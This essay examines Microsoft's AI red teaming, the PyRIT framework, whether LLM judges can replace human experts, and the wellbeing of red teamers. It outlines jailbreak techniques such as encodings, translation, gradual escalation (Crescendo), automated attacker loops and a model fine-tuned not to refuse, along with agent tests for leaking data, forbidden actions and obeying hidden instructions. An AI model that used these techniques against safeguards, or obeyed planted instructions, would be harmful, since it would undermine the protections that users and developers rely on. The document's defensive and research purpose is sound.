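# Blake Bullwinkel on automation, PyRIT and the human element in AI red teaming

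## What is PyRIT, and what role do Bullwinkel and his co-authors give it?

AI red teaming means testing an AI system by acting as an attacker or an ordinary user would, to find harmful or insecure behaviour. The term comes from military exercises in which a red team plays the enemy, and computer security adopted it for simulated break-ins. Generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video, has widened the job. Red teamers may still look for ordinary security flaws, such as outdated software components, but they also look for what Microsoft calls responsible AI harms, including hate speech, bias and encouragement of self-harm. Many tests are attempts at a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce content its safety training should make it refuse.

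Microsoft established its AI Red Team (AIRT) in 2018, when the work mostly concerned security flaws in older kinds of machine learning. The team now tests models, features and finished products from across the company before they ship. In January 2025 Blake Bullwinkel and 25 Microsoft colleagues published an account of this work, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, which contains eight lessons, five case studies and a scheme for describing attacks. The team had run more than 80 operations on more than 100 products by October 2024, according to Microsoft's post introducing the paper.

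Bullwinkel is the paper's first author and one of its two contact authors. He is also the eleventh of twenty authors on *PyRIT*, the 2024 paper by Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues about the team's testing software. Both papers are joint works, so the views in them are the group's.

The *Lessons* paper is a practitioners' report that draws on the team's own operations and illustrates its lessons with cases. It does not include an experiment comparing people and software on the same task. It is therefore good evidence of how a large, experienced team works, but much weaker evidence of what would happen if the team divided the work differently.

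Two of the eight lessons concern that division. One is that automation lets a red team cover more of the risks, and the other is that a team should not use it to take people out of the loop. The authors are mainly referring to PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Tool, an open-source framework that AIRT wrote for its own operations.

### The case for automating

Lesson 4 begins with the problem that there is more testing to do than the available people can handle. There are more products to test, each has a wider range of risks than older software, and a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. Microsoft made a similar argument when it announced PyRIT in February 2024, writing that a team has to try different strategies several times to bring out even one type of risk in one part of one application.

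Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to a certain prompt in 2% of runs. If the runs are independent, a red teamer who tries the prompt *n* times has a 1 − 0.98ⁿ chance of seeing the failure at least once, which is about 64% for 50 tries and 95% for 150. Testing fifteen kinds of harm, with ten prompts for each and 150 tries per prompt, would produce 22,500 answers. Reading them at one a minute would take 375 hours, so reading the answers needs automating at least as much as sending the prompts does.

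Microsoft's example of PyRIT in use is a test of one of its Copilot assistants. The team picked a category of harm, generated several thousand malicious prompts and scored the replies in hours instead of weeks. This is the company's account of one exercise, and it measures throughput. It doesn't show what a person working for those weeks would have found that the software missed.

In its 2024 announcement, Microsoft said that PyRIT identifies "hot spots" for a security professional to explore, and that the professional controls the strategy throughout. It did not present the saving from PyRIT as a way to do without red teamers. Bullwinkel and his co-authors took the same position a year later, arguing that red teaming needs people's expert, cultural and emotional judgement.

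Tori Westerhoff, who leads AIRT's operations, described the resulting routine in an August 2025 interview, Talk Python's *Red Teaming LLMs and GenAI with PyRIT*. The team begins with a guess about where a new system is weak. If it resembles a model they have seen before, for example, they may guess that it is vulnerable to encoded text or certain languages. They use PyRIT to test the guess with thousands of prompts, then send people wherever the results suggest a weakness. On this account, automated runs mainly help the team decide where people should spend their time.

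### How PyRIT works

PyRIT began in 2022 as a set of one-off scripts. Roman Lutz, an engineer on the project, recalled in the same interview that the first aim was to spare red teamers from copying prompts out of a spreadsheet by hand. By 2024, Lopez Munoz and colleagues described a framework with six kinds of component that users combine as needed. They also said it had been used in more than 100 operations. That figure is hard to reconcile with the 80-odd operations in the *Lessons* paper, though perhaps Lopez Munoz and colleagues were counting products.

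Datasets hold ready-made prompts and templates with a gap where the software inserts a prompt. Many of the templates are jailbreaks that were already public. Converters change a prompt's form. The simplest ones replace letters with look-alikes or put the text into Morse code or a cipher. Others use a language model to translate or rephrase it, and some turn it into speech or into writing on an image. Lutz said such tricks work surprisingly often, since a content filter tuned to English may miss the same request in another form. A target is anything PyRIT can send a prompt to. It is usually the model or application under test, but it can also be an email inbox or a web page, where an AI system may later read a planted instruction.

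Scorers label the target's replies. A scorer may be a fixed rule, a conventional classifier or another language model, and its label may be true or false, a point on a scale or a category. Lutz called scoring arguably one of the hardest problems in automated red teaming. PyRIT lets users combine scorers, so that an attack counts as a success only if the reply is not a refusal and a second scorer has also detected, for example, violent content. Memory is the database of every exchange. It keeps each prompt in both its original and its converted form, because encoded text is hard to read. The orchestrator coordinates the other five components. It may simply convert and send a list of prompts, or it may run half a dozen models against one target over a long conversation.

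The conversational version is a loop:

1. A red teamer writes down an objective, such as getting the target to produce hate speech, and any strategy to follow.
2. An attacker model turns the objective into a message, which the orchestrator passes through any converters and sends to the target.
3. The target replies, and a scorer checks the reply against the objective.
4. If the attack has failed, the attacker model receives the result as feedback and revises its message.

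The loop ends when the scorer registers a success or the conversation reaches its turn limit. Most current models refuse to write attacks, and may also refuse to grade harmful text. Lutz explained that AIRT therefore uses a model it has fine-tuned (trained further) not to refuse.

Lopez Munoz and colleagues demonstrated the loop on Gandalf, an online game from the security company Lakera in which the player tries to talk a chatbot into revealing a password. The game has ten levels, each with stronger defences than the last. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the attacker, PyRIT extracted the passwords for levels 1 to 4. The attacker had an advantage because it kept a record of the conversation and could learn from its failures, whereas Gandalf handled each message without any memory of earlier ones. The authors give no success rate and no results for the six harder levels, so the test shows that the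 loop works but gives little evidence of how well.

The conversations they print also show that scorers can make mistakes. In one, Gandalf gives the level 1 password with one wrong letter. In another, it only lists the letters of the level 2 password and leaves out a repeated T. The scorer marked both as successes, though typing either answer into the game would have immediately revealed the error.

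An attacker can use a loop of this kind as well as a tester can. Bullwinkel and his co-authors acknowledge that the technology is dual-use, and Lopez Munoz and colleagues list as one of PyRIT's merits that it makes attacks from the research literature easier to run. They published it so that other organisations could find the weaknesses in their own systems, and Microsoft wrote in 2024 that sharing such resources "raises all boats". The dual-use objection is somewhat weaker because so much of what PyRIT packages was already public. Microsoft does not share the component that might help an attacker most, the model trained not to refuse. Lutz said that sharing it "would be really counter to keeping everybody safe".

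### The Phi-3 operation

The clearest example of how AIRT divided the work in practice is its testing of Phi-3, a family of small models whose weights Microsoft released in 2024. The team spent six weeks on what it calls a break-fix cycle, in which red teamers look for failures, the developers train the model further to remove them, and the red teamers test again. The operation covered text and vision models and 15 categories of harm, including chemical and biological weapons, election information, hate speech and sexual content. PyRIT handled more than a thousand prompts. It processed single messages in bulk, sending a whole dataset to the model and then scoring the stored replies with instructions specific to each harm.

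For the text models the team imagined two adversaries, one with little skill and one with rather more, and tested each in single messages and in conversations. Lopez Munoz and colleagues set out the four combinations:

| | Single message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Low-skilled adversary | Plain requests in English for harmful content | Requests for harmful content over several turns, automated with PyRIT |
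| Intermediate adversary | Common encodings, translation into less widely used languages, public jailbreaks | Priming the model to agree, and gradual escalation, tested manually |

A person had to direct the conversation, although software could keep sending prompts. Gradual escalation means starting with something innocent and moving towards the harmful request in small steps, each of which looks reasonable after the last. Microsoft researchers had published the technique under the name Crescendo.

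Harmful output fell in every category over the cycle. The authors warn that their percentages are inflated because the red teamers wrote the prompts to elicit harm. The figures can help compare successive versions of the model, but they do not show how often an ordinary user would get a harmful reply. They also cover the whole cycle, including retraining, so they do not show how much PyRIT contributed.

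The division between asking and steering did not last. The paper that describes red teamers escalating by hand already lists Crescendo among the attacks PyRIT can run, and by June 2026 the library in Microsoft's *Scenarios* offered it in several variants. Westerhoff described this as normal. Her red teamers discover a technique by hand and build it into PyRIT once they think it is robust enough. If so, a list of tasks that need a person today is a poor guide to which will need one in two years. Discovering new techniques stays with people longest, but only for as long as they are better at it.

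### PyRIT in 2026

The software has changed considerably since the *Lessons* paper. Version 1.0.0 appeared on 24 July 2026 with a new architecture, according to Rubinlake's *PyRIT Assess*, and the current release in early December was 1.2.1. It combines a command-line scanner, a graphical interface and the Python framework, according to Microsoft's package page, *PyRIT*. Microsoft now refers readers to a newer white paper, *PyRIT: Democratizing AI Red Teaming Through Open-Source Tooling*, for the design principles.

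Microsoft's *PyRIT Scanner* explains that a user runs the scanner by naming a target and picking a scenario, a reusable bundle of attack methods, prompts and scoring. The library held ten scenarios in June 2026. They cover jailbreaks, malware, scams, leaks of confidential data and psychosocial harm, meaning damage to a user's mental health, relationships or wellbeing. Another scenario automates part of the choice of tactics. For each objective, it usually picks the technique with the best record so far and occasionally picks a random one. In 2024 Microsoft had reserved strategy for the security professional, so this scenario takes over a small part of that role. By default, most scenarios draw at most four objectives from each dataset, so a default scan is a spot check, much smaller than the Copilot exercise, which used several thousand prompts.

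Lutz said in 2025 that his team built PyRIT around the human red teamer, not as a benchmark that runs unattended. With the scanner, it can now do that too. PyRIT also gives people more control than it once did. It used to let a person step into the automated loop at two points, to edit or discard a proposed attack and to decide the score. Microsoft has since deprecated those features in favour of a graphical interface, CoPyRIT, and describes them in *PyRIT GUI (CoPyRIT)* as too limited. In CoPyRIT, a red teamer can attack the target directly from a browser, attach images or audio, and branch a conversation at any point to try another continuation. Each attack carries labels for the person and the operation. Other red teamers' past conversations are read-only, so anyone who wants to continue one must first branch it into a new attack.

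Microsoft (2025) introduced the AI Red Teaming Agent, a more automatic product built on PyRIT, in April 2025 as part of Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. In November, Microsoft extended it to test AI agents, which use tools and take actions on a user's behalf. The product gives the agent being tested simulated tools containing synthetic data, then tries to make it leak the data, carry out forbidden actions or obey instructions hidden in a document. For forbidden actions, it checks the agent's tool calls as well as its text. Staff with no technical training can start a run without writing code, but someone must first confirm or amend the list of prohibited actions, because these depend on the organisation using the agent.

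PyRIT by itself works less well on agents. Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) tested it on scenarios such as role escalation, false memories and manipulated goals. The evaluators rated its coverage at over 95% for core red teaming tasks, 80% for prompt-level tests on agents, and only 40% for checking what an agent actually does. These are their own ratings of coverage, not attack success rates. The last rating is lower because PyRIT reads replies, so if an attack persuades an agent to transfer money, PyRIT captures the agent's answer but not whether any money moved. This is a serious gap for systems whose worst failures are actions. PyRIT also can't track an agent's internal state or test several agents together.

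The Alliance tested the older orchestrator design and published in June, a few weeks before version 1.0 was released. Microsoft has also been working on the problem outside PyRIT, with the Foundry agent and RAMPART, an open-source framework it built on PyRIT for testing agents during development.

The evaluators also complained that PyRIT needs an expert to set the objectives, keep the prompts up to date, choose good enough attacker and scorer models, and work around those models' refusals. It is hard for beginners to learn, partly because they have so many components to choose from. In April 2026, vsriramdas counted more than 53 datasets, more than 70 converters and six attack strategies in *Securing Your AI Agents Before They Ship* (2026), a post on a Microsoft developer blog, and cautioned that these are building blocks, not a pipeline. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026)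 presents a rival approach, in which the user states an objective in ordinary language and an AI agent assembles the tests, runs them and reports the results. Simpler tools also seem to be more popular. In November 2026, PyRIT had about 4,800 stars on GitHub, compared with about 10,000 for NVIDIA's scanner garak and 27,000 for Promptfoo, according to Agent Security Index's *Best AI Red Teaming Tools in 2026* (2026). Stars measure popularity among developers, though, so a tool for specialists will have fewer of them.

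Microsoft has continued to recruit people to find risks in AI systems. Three days after version 1.0 came out, Siva Kumar (2026), who co-wrote the PyRIT paper, presented the External Red Team Alliance in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*. Through the alliance, the company works with universities, independent researchers and regional experts.

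## Which judgements does the paper reserve for people, and do they still need them?

In Lesson 5, Bullwinkel and his co-authors describe three kinds of judgement that they think red teams should leave to people. Subject-matter expertise lets a doctor or a chemist tell whether a specialised answer is dangerous. Cultural competence lets a tester recognise harm outside the English-speaking West, and emotional intelligence lets a tester imagine how a reply would affect the person reading it. They were writing about the models of 2024. Researchers have since tested language models on some of these judgements, mostly in medicine and mental health, and the models have done better than the paper's wording suggests they would.

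### Subject-matter expertise

Bullwinkel and his co-authors find that an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output, works well for simple tasks such as spotting hate speech or explicit sexual content. They consider it less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and write that only experts can evaluate such content accurately. In several operations, AIRT called in specialists because neither its own staff nor a model could tell how risky an answer was. The paper gives no error rates for the specialists or the models.

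Research from the same period supports them. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024), Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to compare two models' answers to 25 questions in their field. GPT-4 judged the same pairs and agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60%. Telling it to act as an expert raised both figures by four points. Chance agreement would be about 50%, while the experts agreed with one another 75% of the time in dietetics and 72% in mental health. GPT-4 often overlooked harmful or inaccurate advice. It tended to favour detail, whereas the experts wanted answers that a client could take in.

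Newer judges do better, especially on well-defined questions. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies. In the 13 whose plain agreement rates they compare, judges agreed with experts between 66% and 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. Agreement was highest on multiple-choice questions based on clinical guidelines, and was 73% for mental-health counselling. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini and trained annotators gave the same label to 95% of 3,864 checklist items, in English and Chinese. In these studies, someone had already decided what a good answer contains and split it into small questions, which is rarely the case in red teaming.

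A fairer test is whether a model judge agrees with experts as often as the experts agree with one another. GPT-4 failed this test in 2024. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a jury of models scored within one point of a clinician 79% to 93% of the time, depending on the quality being rated, while clinicians scored within one point of each other 63% to 93% of the time. Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, had specialist panels score models' diagnoses of patients at a Johannesburg hospital, then gave 30 of the diagnoses to a second panel. A jury of three models matched the original scores more closely than the second panel did, but the jury had an advantage because the researchers had calibrated it on the panels' scores. Both the jury and the second panel had the original panel's diagnosis as an answer key.

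The judges can be too strict or too lenient. The jury in *PatientAgentBench* was stricter than the clinicians on safety, by almost a point on average. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), which tested whether models admit uncertainty, all four LLM judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician on a sample of 50 answers. A red team needs to know which way its scorer errs, because lenient scoring misses failures and strict scoring produces false alarms that make real failures harder to find.

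Li and colleagues also report two reasons to doubt a single agreement figure. One judge agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items, but with the majority of experts on only 51%. Another judge's agreement beyond chance when checking medical concepts fell from 0.78 to 0.24, on a scale where 1 is perfect, after the researchers altered the concepts. That drop matters for red teamers because they work largely with altered material. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends checking a judge against physicians separately on each criterion, because a judge that agrees with them about completeness may not agree about safety.

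Experts may no longer be the only ones who can grade medical answers accurately, at least once experts have written the marking scheme. None of these studies covers cybersecurity or weapons. In cybersecurity, a tester can often run the code to see whether an attack works. Nobody can safely test instructions for a nerve agent by following them, so expert opinion remains the main way to judge them.

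Even a good scorer leaves work for people when harm is rare. In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 responses are harmful. A scorer catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, so it flags 18 harmful responses and 49 harmless ones. Counting all 67 as harmful would give a failure rate of 6.7%, more than three times the true 2%. Someone therefore has to review the flags, but that means reading 67 responses instead of 1,000. The two harmful responses that the scorer missed are harder to find. A reviewer who read 100 of the 933 unflagged responses at random would have about a one-in-five chance of finding at least one.

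This scorer judges 94.9% of the responses correctly. A scorer that never flagged anything would judge 98% correctly, so a high agreement rate means little when harm is rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

AIRT found that the LLM scorers in its own tool, PyRIT, sometimes flagged harmless replies that merely sounded dangerous and missed harmful ones that came with disclaimers and polite language (Song, 2026, *Scoring Scorers*). A false alarm can also end a multi-turn attack too early, causing the team to miss a finding. Members of the team and outside experts therefore spent months grading several hundred examples by hand. PyRIT can now show, alongside test results, how well a scorer matches those human labels.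 People no longer have to grade every response, but they still grade the sample that the team uses to judge how far to trust the scorer.

### Cultural competence

Most AI research takes place in Western settings, and most training data and safety tests are in English. Bullwinkel and his co-authors conclude that people from diverse cultural backgrounds should help to design the tests. Their own example is partly evidence against this. Microsoft did the post-training of Phi-3.5, a family of multilingual models, only in English, and that stage includes safety training. When AIRT tested the models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over "surprisingly well" to the other three languages.

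If safety behaviour carries over, a team has less reason to repeat every test in every language. But models are trained on plenty of text in all four languages, and the authors say the trend needs checking in languages with less training text. The test also left open the more basic question of whether people in Mexico or Peru would draw up the same list of harms. A refusal in Spanish shows only that the model can recognise, in Spanish, a harm its English training taught it to avoid.

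Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has gathered evidence on both points. In November 2024 it brought together 54 specialists in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies, from nine Asian countries, to test four models for cultural bias. They worked in English and a regional language, and wrote as ordinary users would. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), annotators accepted 1,335 of the 2,209 responses that participants submitted as real failures. Of these, 69.4% were in a regional language and 86.1% took a single prompt. These percentages are shares of the accepted failures, not failure rates. The participants' command of each language influenced the language split, and the scoring system rewarded single prompts.

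The specialists' choices of what to look for are more informative. Before the challenge, those from each country named their three main concerns about bias, and the lists varied. India's group added caste as a priority, and South Korea's added physical appearance. Flattering questions, such as which South Korean province has the prettiest people, were particularly good at drawing out bias. A scorer designed to detect insults would probably pass a biased answer to that question. IMDA also recommends setting the threshold for harm by consultation, so that it fits each country's expectations.

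A second challenge, with more than 80 participants from 14 countries, tested whether applications would leak protected data. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) compares attempts on the same application in English and Khmer. Extracting the data took 58 techniques and just over an hour in English, but only one simple question in Khmer. This is a single application, but it is a reason for caution in extending the Phi-3.5 result to languages with little training data. Automation can help to fill this gap, because PyRIT can translate prompts in bulk and whether a password has leaked does not depend on culture.

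Some researchers have also tried to simulate the diversity of testers. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite attack prompts in the character of invented people, then tried the prompts on six models. Expert red-teamer personas, generated to suit each prompt, raised the average attack success rate from 15.3% to 22.3%. Personas of two ordinary users, a stay-at-home mother and a yoga instructor, did slightly worse than no persona, though the yoga instructor's prompts were more varied.

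The researchers also asked 11 practitioners to write their own personas. Ten wrote about themselves, often mentioning their hobbies, profession or where they grew up. The prompts generated from these personas surprised all 11 practitioners, and even unrealistic prompts gave them ideas. Deng and colleagues concede that personas are far from capturing real people's expertise and lived experience, and can be stereotypical. Another limit of their design is that the personas affected only the prompts, while GPT-4o always judged whether the answers were harmful.

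Microsoft is looking for real people with this knowledge through its External Red Team Alliance. It has funded 18 university labs on six continents, with no conditions on the research, and wants outside specialists to take part in operations. Siva Kumar thanks Bullwinkel, among others, for contributing to the project. The *Lessons* paper left open how to adapt red teaming to other languages and cultures, which the alliance partly addresses. The announcement includes no findings on how much the outsiders add.

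### Emotional intelligence

Bullwinkel and his co-authors think the need for people is perhaps most evident in questions such as how people would interpret a reply in different contexts, or whether it makes the red teamer uncomfortable. They argue that "only human operators can assess the full range of interactions" between AI systems and the public.

In the paper's third case study, red teamers tested chatbots by playing distressed users who had lost a loved one, wanted mental-health advice or intended self-harm. These users make sincere requests rather than attacks, and the danger is that the chatbot answers them badly. AIRT was drawing up guidelines for this work with Microsoft Research and experts in psychology, sociology and medicine. The guidelines cover the scenario a tester needs to set up, examples of acceptable and risky system behaviour, and the possible harm to the user, graded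 by severity. The paper does not report how often the chatbots failed.

PyRIT can now automate much of this procedure. Microsoft's *Automating and Evaluating Psychosocial Harms* describes a test in which one model plays a user in crisis and another scores the conversation. The scorer reads the whole exchange, because these harms often build up over several turns. It follows a rubric based on Mental Health First Aid, a training programme whose steps include assessing the risk, listening without judgement and encouraging professional help. Microsoft demonstrates the scorer on three conversations, which is too few to establish its accuracy.

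One of the three shows how much a person still decides. The assistant began well but later overlooked a warning sign, and the scorer gave the conversation 0.75 on a scale from 0 (not harmful) to 1 (extremely harmful). The automated attack that follows counts only a score of 1 as a success for the attacker, so this conversation would count as a pass. Someone at Microsoft chose that threshold, and a psychologist might well have set it lower.

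Human operators cannot assess the full range of interactions alone either. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Someone reading messages at random would have to read about 10,000 to find one, so people need software to find these conversations.

Judging the responses is a separate problem, and clinicians often disagree. OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 responses in serious mental-health situations, and reports 71% to 77% agreement among them. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 responses. Although all three had trained in the United States, their reliability was between 0.087 and 0.295, where 1 is perfect consistency. The clinicians who rated chatbots' conversations with adolescents for *SAFE-Teen* (2026) still struggled to agree on how to balance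 different approaches to safety after two calibration sessions.

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) compares an LLM judge's scores with 488 ratings of concerning chatbot behaviour by 27 clinicians. The judge's scores correlated more strongly with an individual clinician's ratings (0.49) than two clinicians' ratings did with each other (0.41). If each clinician's rating combines a shared professional view with independent quirks, the correlation between one clinician and the shared view would be √0.41, or about 0.64, and between the judge and the shared view 0.49 ÷ 0.64, or about 0.77. On that assumption, the judge is a better guide to what clinicians collectively think than a typical clinician is.

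The study of the three psychiatrists is a reason to doubt the assumption. According to the study, they disagreed because they held different principles about what a good response is, and better calibration could not resolve this. If one psychiatrist wants a chatbot to refer the user to a crisis line at once, and another wants it to keep the user talking, the midpoint between their scores may represent a view that neither holds.

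### Accuracy and authority

Lesson 5 mixes an empirical claim, that people currently judge these outputs more accurately than models do, with a normative one, that people should decide what counts as harm. Bullwinkel and his co-authors make the empirical claim when they write that only experts can evaluate medical content accurately. Their call for people from diverse cultures to help redefine harms for different political and cultural contexts is also about who should have the authority to decide.

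Better models have already weakened the empirical claim considerably in parts of medicine and mental health, and they can overturn it. But greater accuracy cannot overturn the normative claim, because accuracy has to be measured against a standard, and all the agreement figures above are based on labels that people supplied. Where people agree on the standard and a model applies it more consistently than they do, it makes sense to let the model grade. But if psychiatrists disagree on principle, or countries have different lists of biases, someone has to settle the standard before anyone can measure a model's accuracy.

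A model might one day predict very well what a panel of Indonesians would call offensive, which would save the panel a lot of reading. But the prediction would be correct only because it matched the panel's opinion, and someone would need to check it again as opinions changed.

However, the normative claim doesn't give red teamers special authority. An engineer at Microsoft has little more right than a model to decide what should offend people in Jakarta. The claim supports IMDA's consultations, or guidelines that psychologists help to write, more than it supports relying on a tester's own discomfort, though that discomfort is still a useful sign that a reply needs a closer look.

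## What does the work do to red teamers, and what protects them?

Bullwinkel and his co-authors discuss the wellbeing of red teamers in one paragraph at the end of Lesson 5. Somebody has to read a reply to judge how it might affect a user, so red teamers may see disproportionate amounts of disturbing content. The authors want teams to give people ways to disengage when they need to and resources to support their mental health. They add that AIRT "continually pulls from and drives wellbeing research". They do not describe AIRT's own arrangements or give figures on staffing, harm or whether any measure works.

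Microsoft has close ties to this research. Jina Suh, a Microsoft researcher whom *Lessons* thanks for feedback, co-wrote much of this research. Suh and Siva Kumar, a *Lessons* co-author, both worked on *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Milton and colleagues, 2024). Suh and three other Microsoft researchers also co-wrote *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024), an essay that calls for studies of who does this work and how it harms them. The essay uses no internal Microsoft information.

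### How the work may cause harm

Much of the evidence comes from content moderators, who review what other people have posted and decide whether it should stay online. Red teamers are also repeatedly exposed to violence, hate speech and sexual abuse, but they have to create the material as well. Gillespie and colleagues describe a red teamer taking on the persona of a harasser, trafficker or terrorist, inventing a plan such a person might follow, and judging the model's output. A red teamer may also play someone vulnerable, such as a user with a history of eating disorders who asks for dieting advice.

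In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) call this "interactional labor". They argue that taking part in something distressing can cause a kind of harm that watching it does not, including moral injury, which is distress at doing or failing to prevent something that violates one's own moral code. Suh is the only one of the paper's nine authors from Microsoft.

It is not obvious that abusing software should have this effect. The closest evidence Pendse and colleagues cite is a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which people gave electric shocks to a learner they knew was not real. They showed physical signs of stress, though weaker ones when the learner communicated only by text. The experiment resembles red teaming fairly well, but it measured stress during a single experiment, not the effect of doing such things for years.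 Pendse and colleagues also cite slaughterhouse workers and soldiers who had killed, but those comparisons are much weaker because the victims were real.

A red teamer can also feel responsible for what the team misses. Unlike a moderator's mistake, which usually affects one post, a failure the team overlooks may reach every user of a product. One red teamer told researchers that people notice the work only when something goes wrong.

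Moderators' rates of illness can't be applied directly to red teamers. They may understate the harm, because moderators, unlike red teamers, don't have to play the abuser. But they may also overstate it, since moderators often see real victims, while much of what red teamers see never happened, and moderators tend to spend more hours on harmful material.

### What the studies found

The main study to include red teamers is *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024). All but one of its authors were at Microsoft Research. In mid-2023 the researchers surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labelled data or red teamed AI systems, and interviewed 22. Nine of those surveyed did some red teaming, and only four of the nine did it exclusively. The researchers recruited through contacts and referrals and chose not to ask where people worked, so the results cannot show working conditions at Microsoft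 or any other company.

Participants described guilt, intrusive thoughts and a heightened alertness to danger. One red teamer had read white supremacist blogs to learn how their writers use language. The better people were at getting a model to produce harmful output, the worse they could feel about themselves. On average, though, respondents rated their sleep between fair and good, and nightmares or intrusive thoughts were rare. Red teamers spent a median of 15 hours a week on harmful content, while most of the full sample spent 30 to 40. When the researchers later presented their findings to 14 workers in workshops, moral injury was among the three problems the workers were least inclined to recognise. This is weak evidence against moral injury in red teamers, because only one of the 14 described their role as testing AI.

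Some participants said they had become hardened, and one thought this could cloud their judgement. This is a particular problem for Lesson 5, in which Bullwinkel and his co-authors treat a red teamer's discomfort as a sign that something may be wrong with a reply. If exposure dulls that discomfort, the most experienced red teamers may be the least able to spot a bad reply this way.

The best clinical measurements available are of moderators. Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *I've Seen Enough*, surveyed 166 moderators, recruited mainly from India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. On standard questionnaires, 26% scored above the cut-off for probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and 48.5% scored above the cut-off for depression. The researchers also compared 19 American moderators with 26 data labellers and technical support workers. Five of the 19 scored above the PTSD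 cut-off, but trained interviewers found the disorder in only one. The interviewers still rated the moderators' symptoms as considerably more severe than the other group's. The questionnaire rates are a poor guide to how many people have the disorder, but the difference between the two groups is a reason for concern.

In the larger sample, the hours a day that moderators spent on distressing content did not predict how severe their symptoms were. Gauthier and colleagues conclude that working conditions and ways of coping matter as well as the amount of exposure. However, their calculation also adjusted for how distressing moderators found their intrusive memories of the work. If longer exposure makes these memories worse, and the memories cause the symptoms, this adjustment would hide part of the effect of exposure.

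Red teaming can also benefit the people who do it. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked 20 South Koreans to draw out a model's prejudices against graduates of regional universities, a group they belonged to. Participants reported stress and negative thoughts about their group, but also a greater sense of agency, and they used their experience of discrimination to find biases. The study is weak evidence about daily work or the people most at risk, because it involved one session of about two hours and the researchers had turned away seven applicants who showed signs of trauma. It does show a drawback of relying on the cultural competence recommended in Lesson 5, since the people who best recognise an insult are often its targets.

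### Which protections have evidence behind them?

Pendse and colleagues took most of their proposals from other professions and collected no new data. None of the studies discussed here tested a protection by giving it to some red teamers and not others, so the evidence for these protections is indirect.

Pendse and colleagues suggest rotating red teamers through a variety of projects, because researchers recommend mixed caseloads to protect social workers from compassion fatigue. A large team can do this easily enough, but if only one member speaks Khmer, nobody else can take over the Khmer tests.

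The case for limiting exposure is somewhat stronger. In *AURA*, people who worked longer hours with harmful content slept worse, and the link was a little stronger for hours worked without a break. Gauthier and colleagues also recommend daily limits, despite their own result on hours. Neither study identifies a safe number of hours.

Researchers have studied blurring, greyscale and muted sound mainly for the images and videos that moderators review. *AURA*'s participants rated playback speed controls the most useful tool, at 4.1 out of 5, and those with longer unbroken exposure found blurring more useful. One participant needed to see images unfiltered to understand their context. Blurring also doesn't help with text, which eight of the nine red teamers worked with, and red teamers need to see the prompts they are writing.

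Pendse and colleagues suggest that red teamers could borrow debriefing from the theatre, where actors use deliberate routines to step out of a role and talk with one another about how it felt. They also suggest that red teamers could use a separate username or computer profile when playing an attacker. The approach suits red teaming because role-play distinguishes it from moderation, but the only support for it is actors' experience.

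The evidence for peer support is better, though it also comes from moderators. Pendse and colleagues cite research in which moderators who talked to colleagues were less distressed, and Gauthier and colleagues found milder symptoms among those who had told more people about their job. In both cases, the distress may have come first and made people withdraw. Confidentiality agreements can discourage such conversations. Pendse and colleagues think these agreements may cover the flaws a red teamer finds but not how the work makes them feel, which would allow red teamers from different companies to form support groups.

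The research on moderators who talked to colleagues also linked lower distress to having mental health services available, but not to using them. The people who seek counselling may be the worst affected, so this does not show that counselling fails. Every respondent to the *AURA* survey had access to professional support, and five of the nine red teamers had used it. Moderators in other studies feared that a counsellor would report them to their employer, or that their stories would traumatise the counsellor. Gillespie and colleagues therefore object to the claim that a public red teaming event was safe because nobody used the on-call therapists.

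The right to refuse a task comes closest to what Bullwinkel and his co-authors mean by disengaging. *Going PLACES* (2026), a project in which students tested image generators, let participants drop out at any time without consequences. Employees may find it harder to say no. Refusal also tends to shift the exposure to someone else. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 practitioners in China. One described a team in which men who disliked reviewing AI-generated pornography left or moved to other work, and managers then gave the reviewing to women, whom they considered less likely to quit.

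### Contractors and crowd workers

Most of these protections depend on an employer providing them. One of *AURA*'s interviewees said the wellbeing sessions at their workplace were "not for vendors". In the United States, contract workers may also lack health insurance to pay for treatment. Pendse and colleagues propose an organisation like the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, which could bargain for debriefing time and healthcare across companies.

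Full-time staff may get little more help. Most of the companies that Ren and colleagues heard about offered no formal psychological support, and one red teamer said staff had to look after their own mental health.

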